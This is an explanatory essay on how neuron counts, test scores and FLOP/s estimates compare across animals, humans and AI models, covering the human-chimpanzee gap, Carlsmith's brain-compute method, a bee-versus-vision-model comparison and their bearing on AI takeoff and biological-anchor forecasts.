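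Researchers still disagree about how well neuron counts predict ability. Caspar and colleagues accept that the counts matter, but they think the relationship is too noisy to predict what a particular species can do. They point out that none of the 16 papers that Jensen and colleagues cite in support used neuron counts directly. Evidence from within species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests, laboratory mice with more neurons do not, and in humans the effect seems moderate and differs between the sexes. Caspar's team had also argued that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer, but withdrew that argument after the new minke whale count.

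Their best argument is that larger bodies may need more neurons to run them, so some of an ape's extra neurons may do nothing for its problem-solving. Body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in telencephalic neuron numbers among mammals, about 90% among primates and 60% among birds. Ravens and humans both have about as many neurons as expected for their size and group. Sol and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for body mass, so body size cannot fully explain the link between neuron number and ability in birds, but nobody has done an equally careful study of mammals.

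Noise makes estimates of computing power especially unreliable, because they work backward from an ability to the number of neurons it needs. If an animal's score is *e* points off the line given earlier, the estimate of *N* is off by a factor of 10^(*e*/*b*). If the score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in neurons, a 20-point error in the score produces a tenfold error in the estimate. The 41-point gap between ravens and great green macaws, which probably have similar numbers of pallial neurons, would produce an error of about a hundredfold.

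Barton and Barrett think both sides are asking the wrong question. They reject the idea that the pallium is an "onboard computer" that receives sensory information, works out what to do and differs between species mainly in its capacity. They compare the debate over brain measures to arguing about whether engine size or the number of cylinders better describes how an engine works. They say the brain debate is worse in one respect, because a car's speed is a real quantity that anyone can measure, while intelligence is an abstraction modelled on humans.

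One of Barton and Barrett's examples concerns the A-not-B task, which psychologists first developed for infants. A baby who fails the task can pass it if the baby wears arm weights during part of the test, or is stood up instead of seated. These changes don't alter the baby's number of neurons, so a difference in score between a lemur and a crow may likewise have as much to do with their bodies as with their brains. This makes it risky to treat the link between pallial neurons and innovation in birds as a measure of general processing power, though it does not account for the link itself.

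### Why test scores cannot measure efficiency

Even if neuron number correlated perfectly with test scores, the scores would only rank animals by ability, without showing how much their abilities differ. An animal that scores 80% on the cylinder test has done better than one that scores 40%, but it makes no sense to say it has twice as much self-control.

This matters as soon as someone divides a score by a number of neurons. Gorillas scored 94.4% on the cylinder test and rhesus macaques 80%. Gorillas have roughly five times as many cortical neurons, going by the estimate of 8 to 9 billion that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite. There are at least two reasonable ways to compare the scores:

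- In percentages, the gorilla's score is 1.18 times the macaque's, so its ability per neuron is 1.18 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.24 times the macaque's.
- In odds of success, the gorilla's 17 to 1 is 4.2 times the macaque's 4 to 1, so its ability per neuron is 4.2 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.84 times the macaque's.

Depending on the calculation, the same data thus make the gorilla look either a quarter as efficient as the macaque or nearly as efficient, and nothing in the data favours either calculation.

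Equal scores seem to avoid the problem. Suppose that an animal's score depends on *c* × *N*, where *N* is its number of pallial neurons and *c* is how much each neuron contributes. We do not need to know how the score depends on this product, as long as a larger product always gives a higher score. If a raven and a chimpanzee score the same, their products must be equal:

*c*(raven) × 1.20 billion = *c*(chimpanzee) × 7.4 billion

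so each raven neuron contributes 7.4 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 6.2 times as much.

But a larger *c* × *N* does not always give a higher score, and both species were already at the maximum on the cylinder test. If the raven's true ability is even slightly lower than the chimpanzee's, the estimate of its advantage per neuron again depends on the slope of the line. Suppose a better test put the raven five points behind. If ten points correspond to a tenfold difference in *c* × *N*, five points correspond to a factor of about 3.2, and the raven's advantage per neuron falls from 6.2 to about 2. If five points correspond to a tenfold difference, the advantage falls to 0.6, which means the chimpanzee's neurons are more efficient.

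The result also depends on the test and on which neurons are counted, as these comparisons show. In each, two animals count as equally able because their scores were the same or nearly the same.

| Animals and test | Neurons counted | Implied advantage per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Raven and chimpanzee, cylinder test | Whole brain | Raven, 13 times |
| Raven and chimpanzee, cylinder test | Pallium | Raven, 6 times |
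| Raven and chimpanzee, cylinder test | Associative areas in the raven, prefrontal cortex in the chimpanzee | About equal |
| Great tit and rhesus macaque, cylinder test | Pallium | Great tit, about 20 times |
| Macaw and squirrel monkey, tool use in the survey | Pallium | Squirrel monkey, 1.4 times |

The figure for great tits is based on an assumed count of about 83 million pallial neurons. In the last row, AI Impacts matched the macaw and the squirrel monkey on neurons in the whole brain, but the macaw has more of its neurons in the pallium. If pallial neurons are the ones that matter, equal ratings mean that the monkey does slightly more with each of them, contrary to the usual account of birds.

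If animals have a general intelligence, measuring it would reduce this dependence on the choice of test. There is decent evidence that primates do. AI Impacts describes work by Reader and colleagues, who found that primates with more reports of tool use also had more reports of social learning and similar behaviour, and that these records correlated at 0.7 with laboratory results. The results for parrots are less consistent. The macaws in Kabadayi and colleagues' study did at least as well as grey parrots on the cylinder test, but *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* reports that grey parrots did better than macaws at waiting for better food.

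Even within one species, the number of distinct abilities that test scores suggest can depend on the choice of tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. The scores pointed to two separate abilities when all four tasks were included, but to a single general ability when the reaction-time task was left out.

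A few abilities have a natural unit, such as the smallest difference between two quantities that an animal can detect. This limit is about 17% for the chimpanzee and 36% for the pigeon, so the chimpanzee is 2.1 times as precise. It also has about 100 times as many neurons in the pallium. If precision grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the pigeon would be nearly 50 times as efficient in its use of neurons. But precision might grow more slowly. When a brain averages the signals of many noisy neurons, the error typically shrinks with the square root of their number. Doubling the precision would then take four times as many neurons, and the pigeon would be about 22 times as efficient. To convert the difference in precision into computing power, we would need to know how precision grows with the number of neurons in real brains.

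## The gap in ability between humans and other apes

No crow or chimpanzee has written software, run a laboratory or designed a weapon, so we can learn little about dangerous capabilities from tests that both animals pass. Comparing chimpanzees with humans is more relevant. Humans have modestly more neurons than chimpanzees but have achieved enormously more.

A human brain has about 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, or between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many using Goriely's range for humans. In the cortex alone, the ratio is about 2.2. Chimpanzees have six times as many neurons in the pallium as ravens but do about equally well on several tests. Humans have only roughly twice as many there as chimpanzees but can do far more, including travel to the Moon. No fixed ratio between neurons and ability fits both comparisons.

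### A primate brain, scaled up

The human brain is about seven times as large as that of a typical mammal of our weight, and many neuroscientists used to explain our intelligence by this relative size. But capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas on the same measure and do worse on cognitive tests, as Herculano-Houzel points out. She also found that our brain is within 10% of the size expected for a primate of our weight, based on the other primates she had measured. On her account, the great apes, especially gorillas, are the exceptions, because their bodies are unusually large for their brains.

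The human brain also has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. With the primate exponent of 1.13, a brain with 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's should weigh about 3.6 times as much, or a little over 1,400 grams, which is close to what a human brain weighs. The chimpanzee's neuron count is itself an estimate, so this is not an independent check. The exponent for rodents is 1.5, according to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), so the same increase in neurons would make a rodent's brain more than five times as heavy.

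"Scaled up" refers to the number of neurons in the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest of the brain, each of which may still be rearranged internally. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about a study by Smaers and Soligo, which found that variation tied to overall brain size accounted for only about a quarter of the differences among primate brains. She saw no conflict, since a region can grow faster than its neighbours and still have the usual number of neurons for its mass. The rearrangements that Smaers and Soligo stressed, in prefrontal wiring and motor control, distinguish great apes and humans as a group from other primates, so they do not obviously explain why humans differ from chimpanzees.

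The prefrontal cortex is the brain region usually proposed to have changed specifically in humans, but the evidence conflicts. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats Korbinian Brodmann's old measurements, which put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) covers work by Gabi and colleagues, who counted neurons and found no relative expansion. Even if Brodmann was right and neurons are distributed in proportion to tissue, humans would have about 4.8 billion prefrontal neurons and chimpanzees 1.3 billion, a roughly fourfold difference that is still less than one order of magnitude.

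### Size, organisation or culture

There are three main explanations of how so small an increase went with so large a gap:

- **Size:** ability rises so steeply with the number of neurons that tripling them was enough.
- **Organisation:** a few changes in how the brain works let humans do much more with each neuron.
- **Culture:** language and imitation let people inherit what earlier generations worked out, and most of what a modern adult can do comes from that inheritance.

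Herculano-Houzel is the best-known defender of the view that brain size explains the gap. She ties ability to the number of cortical neurons, and humans have more of these than even elephants and whales. Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* applied this view to AI and suggested that the abilities of brain-like AI might rise roughly in line with computing power. But if ability rose in proportion to the number of neurons, humans would have only three times a chimpanzee's ability. Size can explain the gap only if, beyond some point, ability rises much faster than the number of neurons.

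A moderate gain in reliability can look like a new kind of mind. Suppose a project takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of projects, while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. However, nobody has shown that extra neurons had this effect in our ancestors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, makes the case for brain organisation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he calls most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the process would probably have taken much less time.

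Brain size seems easy to change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which the human cells that give rise to neurons took nearly five hours longer than the chimpanzee ones to complete one phase of division. It also discusses the idea that these cells go through more rounds of division in humans. If each round doubles the number of cells, fewer than two extra rounds would triple it.

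However, our brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could not get enough calories to support such a large brain until they learned to cook. The evolution of humans from *Australopithecus* may therefore have taken so long because calories were scarce, not because better algorithms were slow to evolve. Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms mattered. If they had only reduced the number of neurons needed for the same thinking, he says, brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra neurons more useful. This is a good reason to think that size and organisation improved together, but as he concedes, it is little help in estimating how much each contributed.

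### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

If humans just have more general intelligence than other apes, they should outperform them by a similar margin on all tasks. If the main human advantage is in learning from others, young children should be far ahead on social tasks before they are ahead on physical ones. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions by giving 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half the test battery that other researchers later adapted for ravens.

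On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees were better than children at using a stick to reach a reward and at combining quantities, while children were better at judging causes before they had handled anything. On the social tasks, children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%.

*Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (Mongabay, 2007) reports that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, which makes the equal physical scores less surprising. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a fair test of adults would have a very different result. The unevenness of the children's results is more informative. A two-year-old's brain is already more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's, yet the children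 were no better overall at reasoning about objects, while they were much better at dealing with people.

The children's social lead may be somewhat inflated. The experimenter was always human, so only the children were interpreting the behavior of their own species. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they had already had time to learn from their culture. But the apes had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them and still lacked a toddler's social skills, so access to human culture is evidently not enough without a brain that can absorb it.

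Chimpanzees learn from each other, as the ones in Zambia did when a trained companion showed them how to open a box, but they may not copy accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth handover. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo cites similar work by Lewis and Laland and infers that culture may become useful quite abruptly once a species copies well enough. A small improvement in the brain could then have a very large effect over many generations.

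### The slow start of technology

The tripling of brain size in human evolution was not enough by itself to produce science. People had brains about as large as ours roughly 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. People with modern-sized brains therefore lived by hunting and gathering for around 96% of that time. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been even larger, never moved beyond hunting and gathering.

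People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, after their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decisive change was in how the brain was organised and came long after brains had reached their present size, because a late mutation in one population would not have reached all the others in time. Growing populations and a warmer climate after the last ice age are more likely causes, and both work through what people could learn and pass on.

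The delay is strong evidence that culture supplied most of humans' visible achievements, but much weaker evidence that individual brains hardly matter. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and thinks they would probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. That is a guess, but the performance of Herrmann and colleagues' apes makes it reasonable. The evidence best fits the view that a larger and perhaps slightly rearranged brain made people good enough at copying and talking to accumulate knowledge, which then produced the rest of the gap.

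In *How special are human brains among animal brains?*, Zhu gives language a similar role. He argues that it let individuals express arbitrarily complex thoughts and let the species accumulate insights, causing a jump in the abilities of both individuals and the species.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

If size explains the gap, a modest amount of extra compute could produce a sudden jump. Three times as many neurons would need about three times the compute to run, assuming each neuron does the same amount of computation. Developers of language models commonly increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large would be trained on three times as much data and take nine times the training compute. An AI model at the level of a chimpanzee would then need only about ten times as much training compute to reach the level of a human.

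If organisation explains the gap, the jump could come without extra compute, because a better design would raise capability per unit of both running and training compute. Yudkowsky criticises biological anchors on the same grounds. He thinks no fixed amount of hardware produces a given level of intelligence, because every improvement in algorithms changes what the hardware can do.

If culture explains the gap, the large gains in ability come from training data. A language model starts with written knowledge that took our species hundreds of thousands of years to build up, and the immense amount of thinking behind it doesn't count towards the model's training compute. A model might therefore reach some human skills with less compute than we would estimate from the human brain. This explanation also implies that progress could slow where models have to discover things that nobody has written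 down.

### Would AI progress jump as well?

People who study AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks like a counterexample. Christiano replies that natural selection favored chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for skill at technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science or culture could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak, and progress should be fairly smooth.

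Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the best evidence available. He argued that evolution did not add very many genes in the step to humans, yet that step brought a huge range of new abilities at once. A brain selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals was general enough to design nuclear plants. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact. He concluded that some small changes in design bring very large gains in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

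Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about chimpanzees than it seems. Christiano accepts that a simple change may have separated humans from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky called it very plausible that AI would become general at an earlier stage than animals did. They disagree about what would happen next. Yudkowsky expects that someone could then run the same design with a hundred times the compute and get something far more powerful before the weaker version had changed the economy. Christiano thinks the weaker version would already have been worth building and selling.

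Much therefore depends on whether developers leave simple improvements untried, as evolution did. Ngo estimated only a 30% chance that humans continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He points out that researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. An overlooked idea also becomes more dangerous with time if it works better on larger computers, because whoever finally tries it will have more compute.

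Others think human evolution is the wrong guide altogether. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the argument that training will create an inner process that improves much faster than the training itself, as human culture changed much faster than human genes. The analogy is weak in one respect, because AI mostly lacks the barrier our ancestors overcame. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and humans gained enormously once they could pass on what they learned. AI developers can already copy a trained model, and they train new ones on an existing written record. This makes a repeat of the human jump less likely, but a better design could still produce a jump.

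## Converting brains into computer operations and testing a bee against an AI model

To compare an animal's brain with an AI model, someone has to convert neurons into FLOP/s. Several later estimates borrow the method that Carlsmith used for the human brain. He asked how much arithmetic it would take to copy the signals that brain cells send each other, and added up two costs:

FLOP/s = (synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron for deciding when to fire)

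| Input for a human brain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With the low values, the synapses require 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s and the firing decisions require 10^11 × 100 = 10^13 FLOP/s. With the high values, each requires 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds heavily and estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

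The firing rates are lower than in many older estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes per second. Electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells, so recordings can make the brain look more active than it is. Carlsmith relies more on evidence from the brain's energy use. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

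One FLOP per signal is enough to add a synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the gradual rise and fall of a synapse's effect. Learning would take a similar number of FLOPs, but including them would not change Carlsmith's rounded estimate.

The computing power needed to simulate when a neuron fires depends on how closely the simulation has to match the real cell. A simple unit like those in AI models, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs about 100 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons, needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s.

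Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. None of these figures is a minimum, and he uses a computer chip, the V100, to show how far this kind of count can overshoot. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not understand it might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what it can do.

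The method can also underestimate the computing power needed, because it counts operations at a synapse only when a signal arrives. If every synapse needed updating every millisecond, the synapses alone would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

### The formula applied to a bee and a macaw

The table below applies Carlsmith's ranges for firing rates and computing requirements to two animals. The honeybee figures use the usual estimates of a million neurons and a billion synapses. The macaw figures are based on the assumption that each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, as in humans.

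| | Honeybee | Blue-and-yellow macaw |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 3.14 billion |
| Synapses | 1 billion | 3 to 31 trillion |
| FLOP/s for signals | 10^8 to 10^11 | 3×10^11 to 3×10^15 |
| FLOP/s for firing decisions | 10^8 to 10^12 | 3×10^11 to 3×10^15 |
| Total FLOP/s | 2×10^8 to 10^12 | 6×10^11 to 6×10^15 |

A V100 runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside the macaw's range, so we can't tell from the formula whether one such chip does less computation than a macaw's brain or a hundred times more.

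The true uncertainty is wider, because the firing-rate ranges come mostly from mammals. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 signals per second possible, though unlikely, and that rate would raise the top of the macaw's range to about 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s. If the macaw's small neurons had just 100 synapses each, both ends of its range would fall by only about half, because the firing decisions would take as much computation as before.

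Eleni Shor made the same calculation for bees in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), posted on the forum LessWrong under the username guicost. Using values near the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, Shor estimated 3×10^9 FLOP/s for the synapses and 10^10 for the firing decisions, or 1.3×10^10 in total. About three-quarters of the total therefore comes from the choice of neuron model, which is not specific to bees. Shor also cites evidence that small animals perceive faster changes than large ones, so signals may cross a bee's synapses more often than a human's.

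Converting to FLOP/s does not help with comparisons between animals either. If ravens and chimpanzees have the same firing rates and computation per neuron, those values cancel out, leaving only the 13-fold difference in neurons. If the values can differ between species, the formula allows almost any answer. With every raven value at the top of its range and every chimpanzee value at the bottom, the raven's brain would do nearly 800 times as much computation as the chimpanzee's. Evidence such as glucose use makes that very unlikely, but the formula does not rule it out.

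### A deep network that imitates one neuron

Even Carlsmith's highest figure for firing decisions treats a neuron as a single compartment. Real neurons have dendrites, branches that collect incoming signals and can combine them in complicated ways before the signals reach the cell body.

Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a neuron's computation is, in a study first posted as a preprint in 2019, revised in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They took a detailed simulation of one type of neuron from the cortex, sent random signals to its synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Small networks failed. A good match took seven layers with 128 channels each in the 2020 preprint, and five to eight layers in the journal version.

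Carlsmith estimated the running compute of the preprint's network. The simulated neuron had 1,278 synaptic inputs, and each layer of the network took in 35 time steps:

- first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 18 million FLOP for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or roughly 2×10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the human brain needed this much, the brain would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. A bee's million neurons would need 2×10^16 FLOP/s, more than his central estimate for a human.

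Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a molecule at synapses whose effect depends on the cell's voltage. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed this voltage dependence from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell.

The result is a reason to take higher estimates seriously, but it is weak evidence that brains do 10^21 FLOP/s of useful work. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might be enough. They also required their network to predict every spike to the millisecond, and the brain may not need that precision. Most importantly, predicting a system can take more computation than the system itself can usefully do, as when a supercomputer is needed to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest testing this directly by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such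 as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's study, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Estimates for the retina show that imitating cells can take far more computation than doing their job. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and movement as the retina does would take 10^9 calculations per second, allowing 100 calculations for each of a million nerve fibres, ten times a second. Carlsmith looked at two later neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells, and estimated that covering a whole retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s with one and 10^14 with the other. Moravec's figure is too low for the whole retina, which does more than detect edges and movement, but the missing functions seem unlikely to account for all of a 10,000-fold difference.

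Some neurons also have known functions that seem to require little computation. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use the chemistry and electricity of its branches to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A computer can do these operations directly, without simulating the cell.

### Newer estimates and simulated flies

Work since 2020 has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a hundredfold spread, and describes the figure as a deliberately rough yardstick. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware needed to emulate a brain "radically uncertain" and repeats a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human, because nobody yet knows how much biological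 detail matters.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on both the neuron model and the length of the time step. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), one of the simplest spiking models takes about 5 operations per step, and a slightly richer one takes about 28. But the richer model needs steps a tenth as long, so it takes about 56 times as many operations to simulate a second of activity.

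Others reject the conversion altogether. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) describes machines that connect living neurons to electronics, a setup that seems ideal for comparing the two. It reports how much power 67 of these machines used but gives no FLOP figures for the neurons, arguing that nobody has characterised their computing capacity well enough.

Wiring maps replace one of the formula's guesses with a count. The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or about 360 synapses per neuron. This is well below the human range of 1,000 to 10,000, so applying human values to insects can be misleading. Most of the uncertainty remains even with the fly's real counts. The formula gives about 2×10^7 to 1.5×10^11 FLOP/s, and nearly all of the upper figure comes from firing decisions.

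A single graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the fly's wiring map on chips designed to work more like neurons. It also points out that storing one byte for each of the human brain's 10^15 synapses would take a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of brains as large as a mammal's more than FLOP/s does.

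A simulation with the right wiring may still not behave like a real fly. Fly models reproduce the known activity of some circuits, but most models leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and wiring maps rarely show the molecules that determine how a synapse works. Computing power is not the obstacle, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, its 302 neurons would need only 3×10^8 FLOP/s, which is trivial for a modern computer. Yet after decades of research, models reproduce only specific behaviours of the worm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Until a simulated animal behaves like the real one, we can't use the compute it runs on to judge how much is enough.

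### A bee against a small vision model

The alternative is to compare a brain's results with an AI model's, ignoring how the brain works. Ajeya Cotra had argued that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing. If true, this would support using brains to forecast AI. Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim on one task, sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples.

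The bees' results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which worked like this:

1. A bee enters a maze and sees a sample picture on the wall of the first chamber.
2. It flies through a hole into a second chamber, from which it can see four pictures on the far wall of a third.
3. It flies on and lands at one of the four pictures. The one that matches the sample leads to sugar water.

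The bees trained for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, and only had to find a picture identical to the sample. The researchers then tested them with new pictures in which the correct choice was not identical to the sample but belonged to the same category (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

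The bees did no better when the pictures were identical, so their mistakes probably had little to do with failing to grasp the categories. Shor suspects that poor eyesight was the cause. From where the bees made their choice, each picture would have looked about as sharp as a 20-by-20-pixel image.

For comparison, Shor chose a model by Lee and colleagues (2019) that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. The bees had an easier task, with only four categories, and Shor estimates that they would have scored about 55% with five. Other models scored up to about 90% on the same benchmark, but Shor picked the one whose score was closest to the bees'.

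The bee's side of the calculation starts from the 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s for its whole brain. Shor counts only the mushroom bodies, which hold about a third of the neurons, and assumes that a decision takes five seconds:

4×10^9 FLOP/s × 5 s = 2×10^10 FLOP per picture

Zhang and colleagues did not report how long the bees took to decide, but they did report that each bee made about two visits in a ten-minute test session. With about ten bees, that makes 30 seconds per visit. This includes flying and time between visits, so Shor cut the figure to five seconds, which the post calls somewhat arbitrary.

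Shor based the estimate for the model on a similar network, ResNet-18, which needs about 5×10^8 FLOP for a 112-by-112-pixel picture. Lee and colleagues' network has 12 layers instead of 18 and takes smaller pictures. Scaling down for both differences gives about 2×10^7 FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the bee's figure.

Shor says counting the model's operations directly would probably be more accurate. The model has fewer layers than ResNet-18, but they are wider, with up to 640 channels, and it processes the picture at full resolution for longer. Adding up the operations in its layers gives about 10^9 FLOP per picture, 50 times Shor's figure. By that count, the model used about a twentieth of the bee's computation rather than a thousandth.

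The other assumptions matter too. Each row of this table changes one of them and keeps the rest of Shor's values.

| Assumption | Shor's value | Alternative | Bee's FLOP ÷ model's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Shor's values | – | – | 1,000 |
| Time to decide | 5 seconds | 1 second | 200 |
| Time to decide | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 6,000 |
| Part of the brain in use | One-third | All of it | About 3,000 |
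| FLOP/s of the whole brain | 1.3×10^10 | 2×10^8 to 10^12 | About 17 to 90,000 |
| Model's FLOP per picture | 2×10^7 | 10^9 | 20 |

Using the direct count for the model and the full range for the bee's brain gives a ratio between about 0.3 and 1,800. The model was probably more efficient on this task, but the bee could have been.

### Objections to the bee comparison

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison was biased towards the model. A bee uses its visual system to judge distances, detect movement and steer, while Lee and colleagues' model only classifies pictures. Any specialised system should beat a general one at its own task. A pocket calculator beats a human brain at arithmetic by a far larger factor, but this doesn't show that a calculator-sized computer could replace an accountant.

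Shah also suspected that the model would do badly on pictures unlike those it had trained on, such as stylised drawings, and that bees would do better. There is little evidence for this, although bees have learned to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones. A bee's score may also understate its ability, because a bee that recognises the right picture may still land elsewhere if it wants something other than sugar water.

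In reply, Shah discounted the result by a factor of about 50. Shor had suggested, as a naive starting point, that transformative AI might run on a thousandth of the computation of a human brain. Shah guessed a twentieth, because such a system would need much more breadth than a picture classifier, though perhaps less than a person has. He called this a wild guess, and it depends on the figure of 1,000. If the ratio were 20, the same discount would mean that transformative AI needs about two and a half times as much running compute as the brain. Shor took the original result as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat sooner, but it is a weak basis for changing a forecast, because the discounted estimate can be either above or below the brain's compute.

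The comparison also leaves out training, where a reader of the post expected bees to do better. Shor agrees that bees learn from far fewer examples than AI models do. The bee's 80 maze visits of 30 seconds each, at 4×10^9 FLOP/s, come to about 10^13 FLOP. But evolution had already shaped the bee's visual system, just as the model had already learned features from thousands of other photographs. Shor thinks the bee's learning in the maze is closer to a language model learning a task from examples in its prompt, which counts as running compute.

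Neither the model's figure nor the bee's is the minimum computation needed for the task. Another reader pointed out that engineers can often cut the computation needed to run such networks at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, by using less precise numbers or skipping connections that contribute almost nothing. A bee that only had to sort pictures could presumably manage with a much smaller brain.

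A broader set of tasks would address Shah's main objection. The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics tested AI agents on simulated versions of animal experiments, including getting around transparent barriers to reach food. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, the "embodied Turing test" of Zador and colleagues (2023). To pass, a virtual animal would have to behave so much like the real one that observers could not tell them apart. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams. So far the proposal is more a concept than a finished test.

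Both approaches would measure a wider range of abilities than sorting pictures, but neither sets a limit on computing power. A competition that ranks agents only by score would rank two agents with the same score equally, even if one used a thousand times the FLOP of the other. To learn about capability per unit of running compute, researchers would have to record each agent's FLOP and find the smallest agent that could match the animal across all the tasks.

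## What the differences between species imply for biological anchors

Differences in efficiency between designs would shift a forecast based on the human brain by an amount that depends on how the forecast derives a date from the brain.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She split this into two questions. The first, to which animals are relevant, is how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. The second is when anyone would be able to pay for that much compute.

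### Six estimates of training compute

It is unclear what counts as a brain's training, so Cotra made six estimates from different starting points and weighted each by the probability that it was roughly right.

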